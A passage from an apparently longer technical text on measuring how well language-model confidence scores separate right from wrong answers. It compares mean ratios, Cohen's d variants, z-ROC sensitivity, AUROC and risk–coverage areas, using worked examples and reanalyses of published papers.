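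Analysts also have to choose how to convert uncertainty measures such as entropy into confidence scores. *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens* (2025) takes the reciprocal of entropy but puts a minus sign in front of a related measure, the change in entropy between reasoning steps. Applied to the same positive values, both conversions reverse the order, so they give the same AUROC, but they can give very different averages. Suppose two correct answers have entropies of 0.1 and 1.9, and two incorrect ones both have 0.9. AUROC is 0.5 with either conversion. With a minus sign, the mean is −1.0 for correct answers and −0.9 for incorrect ones, so the model seems slightly more confident when it is wrong. With reciprocals, the means are 5.3 and 1.1, so it seems almost five times as confident when it is right.

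### Scores near the top of the scale

In the earlier example of perfect separation, every correct answer has a score of 1.00 and every incorrect one has 0.99, so the discrimination ratio is only 1.01 and the gap is 0.01. From either number, a reader could wrongly conclude that the scores are almost useless.

In practice, confidence scores often cluster near the top of the scale. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Such clustered scores limit how large the ratio can be, however well they rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

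Poelitz and colleagues provide enough data to calculate such a limit. GPT-4.1 made 554 placements, 53.4% of them correct, and its raw token probabilities averaged 0.973. Even if every correct placement had scored 1, the incorrect ones would have averaged 0.942, so the ratio could not exceed 1.06. When the researchers instead asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, its confidence in the piece it had placed averaged 0.547, which would allow a ratio above 30. Yet the two measures separated correct from incorrect placements about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.644 and 0.648.

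### Where zero is

A ratio of average confidences only makes sense on a scale where zero means no confidence. Log-probabilities don't meet this condition, because a log-probability of 0 means complete certainty. If the mean token log-probability is −0.1 for correct answers and −0.5 for incorrect ones, the ratio of the first to the second is 0.2. A reader who expects a ratio above 1 when the model is more confident in its correct answers would mistakenly conclude that it is more confident in its incorrect ones.

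Adding a constant k to every score might seem a harmless way to make them all positive. The ratio becomes

(k − 0.1)/(k − 0.5) = 1 + 0.4/(k − 0.5),

which can take any value except 1. Adding 10 gives 1.04, adding 1 gives 1.8, and adding 0.6 gives 5. The gap stays at 0.4 throughout, but it depends on the unit of measurement. Switching from natural logarithms to base 2 raises it to 0.58 and leaves the ratio alone. AUROC is unaffected by either change.

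Rescaling scores to run from 0 to 1 changes both the zero point and the unit. If the lowest of the ten example scores, 0.40, becomes 0 and the highest, 0.95, becomes 1, the ratio rises from 1.25 to 1.70 and the gap from 0.16 to 0.29.

Even when confidence is given as a percentage, the ratio between two averages depends on which point of the scale is treated as zero. Yates and colleagues asked people to choose between two options and then give a probability from 50% to 100% that they had chosen correctly, because a pure guess is right half the time. If the averages were 80% for correct answers and 70% for incorrect ones, the ratio would be 80/70, or about 1.14. Measured from 50%, it would be 30/20, or 1.5.

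### Denominators close to zero

When the average confidence for incorrect answers is very small, small changes in it can change the ratio greatly. If the average for correct answers is 0.20, lowering the average for incorrect ones from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the ratio from 20 to 200, while the gap only grows from 0.190 to 0.199. The probabilities of whole sequences can easily be this small.

The harm ratio in *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* is prone to this problem because its low-harm group contains only responses that the jury as a whole scored below 0.2. If a juror averages 0.80 on critical responses, the ratio is 8 when its low-harm average is 0.10 and 16 when it is 0.05. If the juror gives every low-harm response a zero, the ratio is undefined and the framework excludes that dataset from the juror's average ratio, even if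 the juror separated the two groups perfectly by scoring every critical response above zero.

### Averaging ratios

Averaging the ratios from several datasets can give a very different result from pooling the answers and computing one ratio. Suppose a model's average confidences on correct and incorrect answers are 0.90 and 0.60 on one dataset, and 0.20 and 0.01 on another. The ratios are 1.5 and 20, and their average is 10.75, mostly because the second dataset's denominator is so small. If both datasets have the same number of correct answers and the same number of incorrect answers, pooling them gives means of 0.55 and 0.305, and a ratio of about 1.8.

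The two methods also differ within a single dataset. In the ten-answer example, dividing the correct answer's score by the incorrect answer's score in each of the 24 pairs and averaging the results gives 1.38 instead of 1.25. The mean gap is the same either way, because the average difference over the pairs always equals the difference between the averages.

Averaging pairwise ratios can make a useless score look good. Suppose half of the correct answers and half of the incorrect answers score 0.9, and the rest score 0.3. The two distributions are identical, so the ratio of means is 1. But the four equally common pairings give ratios of 1, 3, 1/3 and 1, which average 1.33. The average exceeds 1 because a ratio can't fall below 0 when the incorrect answer scores higher, but has no upper limit when the correct answer does.

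### Spread within the groups

Neither the ratio nor the gap reflects how widely scores vary within each group. If all six correct answers in the example scored 0.783 and all four incorrect ones scored 0.625, the ratio would still be 1.25 and the gap 0.16, but AUROC would rise from 0.75 to 1.

A few extreme scores can also give one group the higher average even when its scores are usually lower. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, and three incorrect ones all score 0.5. The correct answers have the higher mean, with a ratio of 1.13 and a gap of 0.07. But the correct answer scores higher in only three of the nine correct-incorrect pairs, so AUROC is 0.33, which is worse than chance.

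A significance test on the averages does not solve this problem. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) averages hallucination-detection scores separately for the correct and incorrect answers of each of 16 models, then uses a Wilcoxon test to check whether the differences between the two averages center on zero. If all 16 differences had the same sign, the p-value would be about 0.00003 no matter how small they were. The test can show that the difference is consistent across models, but it may still be too small to help separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

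The usual remedy is to divide the gap by a measure of spread, though this adds assumptions. The raw gap is still informative when a single confidence measure is used on one fixed scale. For example, a developer can use it to check whether a new prompt has widened the difference in stated confidence between right and wrong answers. The raw gap is also in the same units that users see. The ratio also requires a scale with a meaningful zero and a denominator well away from zero. Entropy has a true zero, so it can be reasonable to report that a model's entropy is twice as high on wrong answers as on correct ones, but the ratio becomes unstable if entropy on the correct answers is close to zero.

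In either case, a report should show the full distributions alongside the two averages, because the averages don't show how much the distributions overlap. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) plots several uncertainty signals separately for correct and incorrect answers to a set of mathematics problems, and gives each signal's AUROC. The plots show more overlap for mean token entropy (AUROC 0.699) than for the paper's own entropy measure (0.806).

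## Cohen's d and other standardised differences

Cohen's d is the mean gap divided by a standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary around their average. If m₁ is the mean score of the correct answers, m₀ the mean score of the incorrect ones, and s a standard deviation pooled from both groups, then

d = (m₁ − m₀)/s.

A d of 0.5 means the two averages are half a standard deviation apart. Medical researchers often need such a measure because, as *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* explains, different studies may record the same outcome using questionnaires with different ranges.

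Dividing by s solves some problems with raw averages. Adding a constant to every score changes neither the gap nor s, and doubling every score doubles both. So d does not depend on the scale's zero point, and it is the same for log-probabilities in base 2 as for natural logarithms. Negating entropy changes only the sign of d. Unlike the ratio and the gap, d also falls when the scores within each group become more scattered.

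### Choosing the standard deviation

Researchers pool the two standard deviations in at least two ways and call both results Cohen's d. *Not normal*, a simulation study of skewed psychological data, weights each group's variance (its squared standard deviation) by the size of the group:

s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²]/(n₁ + n₀ − 2).

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers, and s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of their scores. *Meaningful Associations Redux*, a guide to effect sizes in research on adolescent brains, uses the simple average of the two variances, (s₁² + s₀²)/2. The two versions give the same result if the groups have the same size or the same standard deviation.

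In small samples, d tends to be too large. Hedges's g corrects this by multiplying the weighted d by 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of answers. The correction is about 10% for ten answers and less than 0.4% for 200.

Glass's delta divides the gap by the standard deviation of only one group, normally the untreated patients. The reason, according to *Standardized mean differences in meta‐analysis*, is that a treatment may change how much patients differ from each other, and this change should not affect the estimate of its benefit. Neither correct nor incorrect answers are an untreated group, so an analyst who uses Glass's delta has to choose arbitrarily which group's standard deviation to use.

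In the ten-answer example, the gap is 0.158, and the standard deviations are 0.169 for correct answers and 0.222 for incorrect ones.

| Measure | Standard deviation used | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's d, weighted | 0.191 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's d, unweighted | 0.197 | 0.80 |
| Hedges's g | 0.191, then multiplied by 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Glass's delta, incorrect answers | 0.222 | 0.71 |
| Glass's delta, correct answers | 0.169 | 0.94 |

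The Davies–Bouldin index, which measures how well groups of points separate, is roughly proportional to 1/d. For two groups, it adds the average distance of each group's points from their own center and divides the sum by the distance between the centers. Lower values mean better separation. In the example, the index is (0.139 + 0.175)/0.158 = 1.98. If standard deviations replace the average distances, the index equals 2/d when both groups have the same standard deviation and d is positive.

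The Davies–Bouldin index also works when each answer is a point in many dimensions. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained a small network to turn the sequence of token confidences in a model's reasoning into a list of numbers. On three datasets, the index generally fell as the network read longer stretches from the end of the reasoning, while the AUROC of the network's final score rose. The two measures can disagree because the index ignores which group scores higher. A one-dimensional score that is always higher on wrong answers than on correct ones has an AUROC of 0 but can still have an excellent index.

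### Converting d to AUROC

If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), AUROC can be calculated from the means and standard deviations alone. Let C be the score of a random correct answer, with mean m₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and I the score of a random incorrect one, with mean m₀ and standard deviation σ₀. The difference C − I is then also normal. Its mean is the gap, and its variance is σ₁² + σ₀², because the variances of independent quantities add. AUROC is the probability that C − I is above zero, so

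AUROC = Φ(gap/√(σ₁² + σ₀²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If both groups have the same standard deviation σ, the denominator is σ√2, and the formula becomes

AUROC = Φ(d/√2).

*Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* (Austin and Steyerberg, 2012) shows that this shorter formula also works for unequal variances if d uses the simple average of the two variances. If d instead weights the variances by group size, the formula works only when the groups have equal sizes or equal variances.

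| d | Cohen's label | AUROC for normal scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | small | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | medium | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | large | 0.71 |
| 1.0 | | 0.76 |
| 2.0 | | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | | 0.98 |
| 4.0 | | 0.998 |

For comparison, men's and women's heights differ by a d of about 2, so a random man is taller than a random woman about 92% of the time. In the ten-answer example, the unweighted d of 0.80 converts to an AUROC of 0.71, while counting the pairs directly gives 0.75.

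Austin and Steyerberg tested the conversion on simulated data. It was accurate up to an AUROC of about 0.80 to 0.90 when the variable was normal in the whole sample, and errors tended to grow as the distributions became more skewed. Among the other distributions they tried, it was least accurate on log-normal data, which have a long tail of high values. On records of 9,298 heart attack patients, the formula gave an AUROC of 0.760 for age as a predictor of death within 30 days, and the observed value was 0.759.

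A "large" d of 0.8 is not very impressive for a confidence score. If the scores of correct and incorrect answers form bell curves of equal size and spread, a d of 0.8 means the curves share 69% of their area and the AUROC is 0.71. At that AUROC, 29% of correct–incorrect pairs are in the wrong order, so a system that withholds its least confident answers will also withhold many correct ones. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed labels such as "large" for planning studies in the behavioral sciences, and only for researchers with no better basis for judging the size of an effect. According to *General formulae for transforming Pearson's r to the scale of Cohen's d*, the cut-offs rest on how much two distributions overlap, a rationale that becomes unclear when one group is much larger than the other.

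*Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* calls the labels "small", "medium" and "large" arbitrary and points out that an intervention with a d of only 0.1 could matter greatly if it reliably reduced suicides. A small shift in an average can be valuable when it applies to many people, but using a confidence score to sort individual answers requires a larger difference.

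### One extreme score

Suppose five correct answers have log-probabilities of −0.1, −0.2, −0.3, −0.4 and −0.5, and five incorrect ones have −0.6, −0.7, −0.8, −0.9 and −1.0. Every correct answer outranks every incorrect one, so AUROC is 1. The means differ by 0.5 and both standard deviations are 0.158, so d is 3.16.

Suppose the lowest incorrect score is −20 instead of −1.0, which can happen if an analyst adds up the log-probabilities of a long answer instead of averaging them. The model is now even less confident in one of its wrong answers, which should count in the score's favor. The gap between the means grows from 0.5 to 4.3, but the pooled standard deviation grows by a larger factor, from 0.158 to 6.09, so d falls to 0.71. Converting this d to AUROC gives 0.69, although the true AUROC is still 1. The Davies–Bouldin index also gets worse, rising from 0.48 to 1.46.

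More data doesn't necessarily help. With n answers in each group, lowering the score of one incorrect answer indefinitely moves d toward √(2/n), which is 0.63 with five answers per group and 0.14 with 100. Adding ordinary answers reduces the outlier's effect on the mean faster than its effect on the standard deviation, although the outlier must also be more extreme to bring d close to the limit.

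An analyst could delete or cap extreme scores, but d would then depend on the chosen cut-off. Using ranks avoids this problem because the lowest score has the same rank whether it is −1.0 or −20.

### The same distributions at different accuracies

Because the usual formula weights variances by group size, d can change with a model's accuracy even if its confidence scores separate right from wrong answers exactly as before. Suppose the gap is 0.10, and the standard deviation is 0.05 for correct answers and 0.20 for incorrect ones. In a large sample:

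| Accuracy | Pooled standard deviation, weighted | Weighted d | Unweighted d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.079 | 1.26 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.146 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.190 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

At 90% accuracy, the pooled standard deviation mostly reflects the correct answers, whose scores are tightly clustered, so it is small and d is large. If incorrect answers were the less variable group, d would rise as accuracy fell. If scores are normally distributed, AUROC is 0.69 in every row, but converting the weighted d of 1.26 to an AUROC would give 0.81.

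A developer who compared a model's d on an easy and a hard dataset might therefore conclude that its confidence scores work much better on the easy one, when the only difference is the number of errors. Delacre, Lakens and Ley (2021), in *Why Hedges’ g∗s based on the non-pooled standard deviation should be reported*, object to the weighted version for groups with unequal variances and recommend an alternative that does not pool the variances by group size. The simple average removes the dependence on accuracy in this example, but it does not reduce the effect of outliers. It also gives a handful of errors as much influence on the denominator as hundreds of correct answers, so it can be very noisy for an accurate model.

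Glass's delta is also the same at every accuracy, but it is 0.5 when calculated with the standard deviation for incorrect answers and 2.0 with the one for correct answers.

### Taking logarithms

Changing the units of the scores doesn't affect d, but a nonlinear change of scale can. In the outlier example, converting the log-probabilities back into probabilities turns −20 into 0.000000002, which is close to zero but no longer far from the other scores. This raises d from 0.71 to 2.09 for the same ten answers, while the AUROC remains 1.

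A change of scale can even make a useless score look good. In the previous section's entropy example, two correct answers had entropies of 0.1 and 1.9, and two incorrect ones had 0.9 each, giving an AUROC of 0.5. Negating the entropies gives a d of −0.11, while taking their reciprocals gives 0.88, which Cohen would label large. The reciprocal of 0.1 is 10, which raises the average for correct answers far above that for incorrect ones.

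Researchers who report Cohen's d need to state the exact scale of the scores. "Log-probability" is ambiguous, because it can mean the sum over an answer's tokens or the average per token, and the two can rank answers differently. Readers also cannot convert a published d for probabilities into the d for log-probabilities without the individual scores.

### The comparisons in *Think Just Enough*

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *Think Just Enough*, use d to compare how well entropy separates right from wrong answers across models and datasets. They propose saving computation by stopping a model's reasoning early when its entropy is low. After a first stage of up to 8,192 tokens, they calculate the entropy over the 20 most probable tokens at each position and average it over the response. If this average is below a threshold, the system returns the answer; otherwise, the model continues reasoning.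 Wrong answers should have higher entropy, so Sharma and Chopra subtract the mean for correct answers from the mean for incorrect ones, and a positive d means the difference is in the expected direction.

One study tested three models on two sets of 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. The nine values of d range from 0.66 to 1.95. The study describes these values as consistently large and treats 0.8 as the threshold for reliable discrimination, but three of the nine are below it.

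The AIME results come from very few errors. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has a d of 1.72 on the 2024 problems. It got 86% of them right after the first stage, which means that it made about four errors. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a study of whether language models can control their internal representations, gives a standard formula for the uncertainty of d:

SE = √[(n₁ + n₀)/(n₁n₀) + d²/(2(n₁ + n₀))].

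With 26 correct answers and four incorrect ones, the standard error (SE) is 0.58. The 95% confidence interval is d ± 1.96 × SE, or about 0.6 to 2.9, which corresponds to AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.98 if the scores are normally distributed. The interval is only approximate because the formula is unreliable for such a small group, but its width shows that four errors are too few to estimate d precisely. About three quarters of the squared SE comes from having only four incorrect answers, so more correct answers, however many, would only lower the SE to 0.50.

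On the 2025 problems, the same model's printed d is only 0.66. Recalculating d from the means and standard deviations in the paper gives different results for some models:

| Model, AIME 2025 | Entropy, correct answers | Entropy, incorrect answers | Printed d | Weighted d | Unweighted d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.475 ± 0.102 | 0.580 ± 0.199 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.775 ± 0.165 | 0.965 ± 0.128 | 1.89 | 1.19 | 1.29 |
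| Qwen3 30B | 0.260 ± 0.096 | 0.449 ± 0.107 | 1.82 | 1.88 | 1.86 |

Sharma and Chopra give the weighted formula in their appendix, but their value of 0.66 for GPT-OSS 120B matches only the unweighted formula. The weighted formula gives 0.81, which would move the model from "medium" to "large" on their scale. On GPQA Diamond, their value for this model is 0.82, which matches the weighted formula and not the unweighted one (0.87). The table therefore seems to mix the two formulas.

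Neither formula gives the 1.89 printed for GPT-OSS 20B. Any weighting of the two groups gives a pooled standard deviation between 0.128 and 0.165, and so a d between 1.15 and 1.48. Either the printed d or one of the printed means or standard deviations must be wrong. If the means and standard deviations are right, Qwen3 30B has the highest d on this dataset, not GPT-OSS 20B.

This affects the stopping threshold as well as the ranking, because two of the paper's four methods for setting the threshold use d. One of them adds σ ln(1 + d) to the mean entropy of correct answers, where σ is the standard deviation of those entropies. For GPT-OSS 20B on AIME 2025, a d of 1.89 gives a threshold of 0.95, and a d of 1.19 gives 0.90. If the entropies of wrong answers are normally distributed, the higher threshold would stop the model's reasoning on about 45% of its wrong first answers, compared with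 about 32% for the lower one. The paper's main results use a simpler threshold, the mean entropy of correct answers, which does not depend on d.

GPQA Diamond has more questions, so its results are more precise, but the differences between models are also smaller. Sharma and Chopra describe GPT-OSS 120B's d of 0.82 as the largest effect among the models they analyzed. The other two models have values of 0.72 and 0.73, and the standard error for each model is about 0.15. In a separate experiment on the same dataset with the same number of candidate tokens, they report a d of 0.60 for GPT-OSS 20B instead of 0.73. This difference of 0.13 is larger than GPT-OSS 120B's lead of 0.09 over the next model.

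The paper's contrast between these models and Llama 3.3 70B, an older instruction-tuned model, has better support. Sharma and Chopra report a d of −0.19 for Llama on GPQA Diamond, with a p-value of 0.23. The minus sign appears to be a mistake, since the printed mean entropy is higher for incorrect answers (0.255) than for correct ones (0.242), which makes d positive under their definition. The gap between Llama's d of about 0.2 and the other models' values of at least 0.7 is still hard to explain by sampling noise alone. Sharma and Chopra infer from this gap that the signal emerges from advanced post-training (the further training a model gets after learning to predict text), but one older model is too little evidence for that because it differs from the others in many ways.

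### Unequal spread and the z-ROC slope

Psychologists who study perception use a version of d that allows for unequal variances and can be estimated from the ROC curve. They convert each true positive rate and false positive rate to a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it. A rate of 50% becomes 0, and a rate of 84% becomes about 1. The converted curve is called a z-ROC.

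If both groups have normal scores, the z-ROC is a straight line. The share of correct answers above a threshold t is Φ((m₁ − t)/σ₁), so its z-score is (m₁ − t)/σ₁. For incorrect answers, the z-score is (m₀ − t)/σ₀. Eliminating t gives

z(true positive rate) = gap/σ₁ + (σ₀/σ₁) × z(false positive rate).

The slope, b = σ₀/σ₁, is the standard deviation of incorrect answers divided by that of correct ones. A slope below 1 means that confidence varies more among correct answers, and a slope above 1 means that it varies more among incorrect ones. If a is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, the sensitivity measure d_a is

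d_a = a × √(2/(1 + b²)).

Substituting a = gap/σ₁ and b = σ₀/σ₁ into the formula for d_a gives the gap divided by √((σ₁² + σ₀²)/2), which is the unweighted d. For normal scores, AUROC is therefore Φ(d_a/√2).

The advantage of d_a is that it is calculated from the ROC curve, which depends only on the order of the scores. Taking logarithms does not change d_a, and neither does moving the lowest score from −1.0 to −20, as long as the analyst uses the same points on the curve. The scores need not be normal if some strictly increasing function would make both groups normal at once. But d_a cannot be calculated when separation is perfect, because every point on the curve then has a true positive rate of 100% or a false positive rate of 0%, and the z-scores of 0% and 100% are infinite.

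Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, calculated these quantities for four models on 5,000 trivia questions, using mean token log-probability as the confidence score. The last column converts each d_a back to an AUROC:

| Model | z-ROC slope | d_a | AUROC | Φ(d_a/√2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 1.18 | 1.47 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.91 | 1.35 | 0.833 | 0.831 |
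| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.78 | 1.12 | 0.792 | 0.786 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.760 | 0.759 |

The converted values are all within 0.006 of the measured AUROCs, so the normal model describes these scores well. In this case, d_a adds almost no information beyond AUROC. The slope does add information, because two models with the same AUROC can have differently shaped ROC curves. A slope below 1 makes the curve steeper at the start, which means more correct answers score above nearly all incorrect ones.

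The slopes also show roughly how much accuracy can distort the weighted d in practice. If Mistral's accuracy rose from 50% to 90% and its two distributions stayed the same, its weighted d would fall by about 9%. The same change in accuracy would raise Llama-3-8B-Base's weighted d by about 7%. These changes are much smaller than in the invented example above, which has a slope of 4. But GPT-OSS 120B had a ratio of almost 2 on AIME 2025, and the choice of formula changed its d from 0.66 to 0.81, though it made only about seven errors.

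Estimates of d_a can also be wrong. In an earlier paper, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), Cacioli grouped the log-probabilities into 20 bins of equal width before fitting the normal model. Mistral's d_a was 1.97 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's was 1.39, which Cacioli took as evidence that Mistral was the better discriminator. But Mistral's AUROC was lower, at 0.713 compared with 0.773 for Llama. For normal scores, a d_a of 1.97 would imply an AUROC of 0.92, so the normal model clearly did not fit Mistral's binned scores. When each bin held an equal number of answers, Mistral's d_a was between 1.45 and 1.59 across temperatures (settings that control how randomly the model chooses tokens).

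Cacioli reports that AUROC was robust to the choice of bins. The later paper casts some doubt on this, because it gave Mistral an AUROC of 0.855 on the same trivia dataset before Cacioli corrected the labels marking answers as right or wrong. Equal-width bins can put many of the most confident answers into one bin, where they all tie. An analyst who has the unbinned scores can avoid this problem by calculating AUROC from them.

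A straight z-ROC supports the normal model, but a high R² for the fitted line is weak evidence that the z-ROC is straight. Both rates rise as the threshold falls, so even a visibly curved z-ROC can have an R² close to 1. Comparing the measured AUROC with Φ(d_a/√2) is a stricter test and would have revealed the problem with Mistral.

### What d adds to AUROC

Once every correct answer outranks every incorrect one, AUROC stays at 1, but d continues to grow as the groups move apart. In the outlier example, before the outlier is introduced, the lowest correct score is −0.5 and the highest incorrect one is −0.6. Lowering all five incorrect scores by 1 would raise d from 3.16 to 9.49 and leave AUROC at 1. The wider margin would make a threshold placed between the groups less likely to fail on new answers. If the scores are normally distributed, a d of 3.16 implies that about 1.3% of future pairs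 will be in the wrong order, even though the sample contains none.

Because d divides the gap between the two means by the standard deviation, it is more informative than the ratio or the gap when scores cluster near the top of the scale. If correct answers average about 1.00 and incorrect ones about 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.001 in each group, the gap is about ten standard deviations, so d is about 10. If the scores within each group are all identical, the standard deviation is zero and d is undefined.

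Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, report values of d in the range where AUROC has little room to rise. They studied wrong answers where the model had still given the right answer substantial probability at the first token. In some of these cases, the right answer could start with several tokens, such as "Saint" or "St", and lost to a single rival token. Yeom and colleagues compared these failures with similar correct answers, using the highest probability of any token that could start the right answer. The size of d was 1.34 for a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, 2.98 for one with 9 billion and 4.30 for one with 72 billion. For normally distributed scores, these values correspond to AUROCs of 0.83, 0.98 and 0.999, so AUROC would barely rise between the two larger models.

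However, the researchers' definition of failure guarantees part of the gap, because a token that loses to a rival must have a probability of at most 50%. A rise in d could also come from a wider gap, less variation within the groups, or both. A bigger model that gives most of its correct answers a probability close to 1, the maximum, will have less variation among them. Separate means and standard deviations for each model would show which change is responsible.

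Cohen's d works best for comparing one confidence measure across similar conditions, when scores are roughly normal and there are enough correct and incorrect answers to estimate both standard deviations. The mean token log-probabilities in Cacioli's later paper come close to meeting these requirements. Stated percentages and agreement among a few samples usually do not, because many of their scores are at the top of the scale. Anyone who publishes d should also report the pooling formula, the scale, the number of correct and incorrect answers, and each group's mean and standard deviation. Those figures made it possible to find the discrepancies in *Think Just Enough*.

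## Accuracy when the least confident answers are withheld

A developer whose system withholds its least confident answers needs two numbers: how many answers remain, and how many of those are wrong. Coverage is the share of questions on which the system gives its answer. Selective risk is the error rate among the answers it gives. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold for answering falls. For the ten-answer example, the points are:

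| Threshold | Answers given | Wrong answers among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 6 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 7 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.29 |
| 0.55 | 8 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 9 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 0.40 | 10 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

Coverage jumps from 0.1 to 0.4 because three answers tie at 0.90. Including a wrong answer raises the error rate and including a correct one lowers it, so a stricter threshold can increase the error rate among the remaining answers. For example, raising the threshold from 0.55 to 0.70 withholds two correct answers and no wrong ones, which raises the error rate from 25% to 33%.

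A developer can set a maximum risk and look for the largest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and look for the smallest risk. In the example, the largest coverage is 0.8 when risk is limited to 25%, and the smallest risk is 20% when coverage must be at least 0.5. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the same kind of rule is optimal for both problems, and also when withholding an answer has a known penalty. Under this rule, the model gives every answer whose expected loss is below a cut-off, withholds every answer above it, and may choose at random whether to give an answer exactly at the cut-off.

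### Areas under the curve

AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the risk a user should expect if someone picks the target coverage at random, with every level equally likely. To calculate it, the analyst uses each answer's score in turn as the threshold and averages the resulting risks. The three answers at 0.90 each contribute 0.25, so AURC is

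(0 + 3 × 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.33 + 0.29 + 0.25 + 0.33 + 0.40)/10 = 0.255.

A lower AURC is better, but even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero, because at full coverage the system also gives its wrong answers. With the six correct answers ranked first, the risk stays at 0 until the seventh answer, then rises through 1/7, 2/8 and 3/9 to 4/10, averaging 0.113 over the ten thresholds. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) subtracts this minimum to get the excess AURC, here 0.255 − 0.113 = 0.14. In the paper's example, a classifier with an error rate of 29% has a minimum AURC of 0.048.

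The excess still depends on accuracy. In a large sample with error rate r, the minimum AURC is r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), while a useless score has an AURC of r because withholding answers at random leaves the error rate unchanged. The excess for a useless score is −(1 − r) ln(1 − r), which is 0.09 at an error rate of 10% and 0.31 at 40%. A normalized version divides the excess by its value for a useless score, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is useless. The ten answers have a normalized excess of 0.50.

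Many researchers who study language models instead plot accuracy against the rejection rate, the share of answers withheld. This is the same curve flipped horizontally and vertically. The area under it, AUARC, equals 1 − AURC if the analyst treats ties the same way for both, so it is 0.745 here.

### The weight of confident errors

AURC depends heavily on the few most confident answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, all with different scores. If its most confident answer is wrong, that error is part of every set of answers the system could give, including the set of one, where the risk is 100%. The error adds 1/1 to the risk at the first threshold, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and so on. In general, an error at rank t among N answers adds

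(1/N) × (1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/N)

to AURC. For 100 answers, this is 0.052 at rank 1, 0.007 at rank 50 and 0.0001 at rank 100. Moving an error from first place to second lowers AURC 50 times as much as moving it from 50th place to 51st.

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) shows that AURC is a weighted error rate. In a large sample, an error with higher confidence than a share G of all answers has weight −ln(1 − G). The average weight over all answers is 1, so AURC is the ordinary error rate adjusted to give more weight to confident errors and less to unconfident ones. An error at the median confidence has a weight of 0.69, and one with higher confidence than 99% of answers has a weight of 4.6. The weight has no upper limit.

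Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that this can give the worse of two systems a better AURC. On CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, a system using a method called DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and better ranking than one whose confidence score was based on repeated runs of a partly switched-off network, yet the second had the better AURC. The DeepGamblers system made 446 errors, and the four most confident of them caused the first four peaks in its curve, up to a coverage of about 0.27. Both systems made their most confident errors on photographs that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC may also magnify the effect of grading mistakes.

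The objection is strongest for a benchmark that ranks general-purpose methods. But a doctor who sees only the few diagnoses that a system does not withhold cares about the error rate among them, which is the selective risk. For this user, a confident error is worse than one the system would withhold. AURC gives very low coverages as much weight as any others, even though one error among a handful of answers determines the risk there. A developer who knows the range of coverage in which the system will be used can avoid this problem by measuring the selective risk in that range.

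### Generalized risk and AUGRC

Traub and colleagues propose a measure called the generalized risk, which is the number of wrong answers the system gives divided by the total number of questions, including those on which it withholds its answer. At a threshold of 0.90, the system in the ten-answer example gives four answers, one of them wrong, so the selective risk is 1/4 and the generalized risk is 1/10. The generalized risk equals the selective risk times coverage. It never falls as coverage grows, and at full coverage it equals the model's overall error rate.

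AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage. An error in first place now counts only about twice as much as one in the middle, compared with seven times for AURC with 100 answers. Three invented rankings of ten answers, two of them wrong, show the difference:

| Ranks of the two wrong answers | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
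| 4 and 5 | 0.375 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

The first two rankings have the same AUROC, but the second has half the AURC. The third has a worse AUROC than the first but a much better AURC. AUGRC is consistent with AUROC in every row.

This agreement follows from a formula that connects the two. Let acc be the model's accuracy. Averaging over coverage amounts to drawing an answer T at random and using its score as the threshold. Generalized risk is then the probability that another random answer, X, is wrong and reaches that threshold. There are two ways for this to happen:

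- Both answers are wrong, which has probability (1 − acc)². Neither has any advantage over the other, so X outranks T half the time. This contributes ½(1 − acc)².
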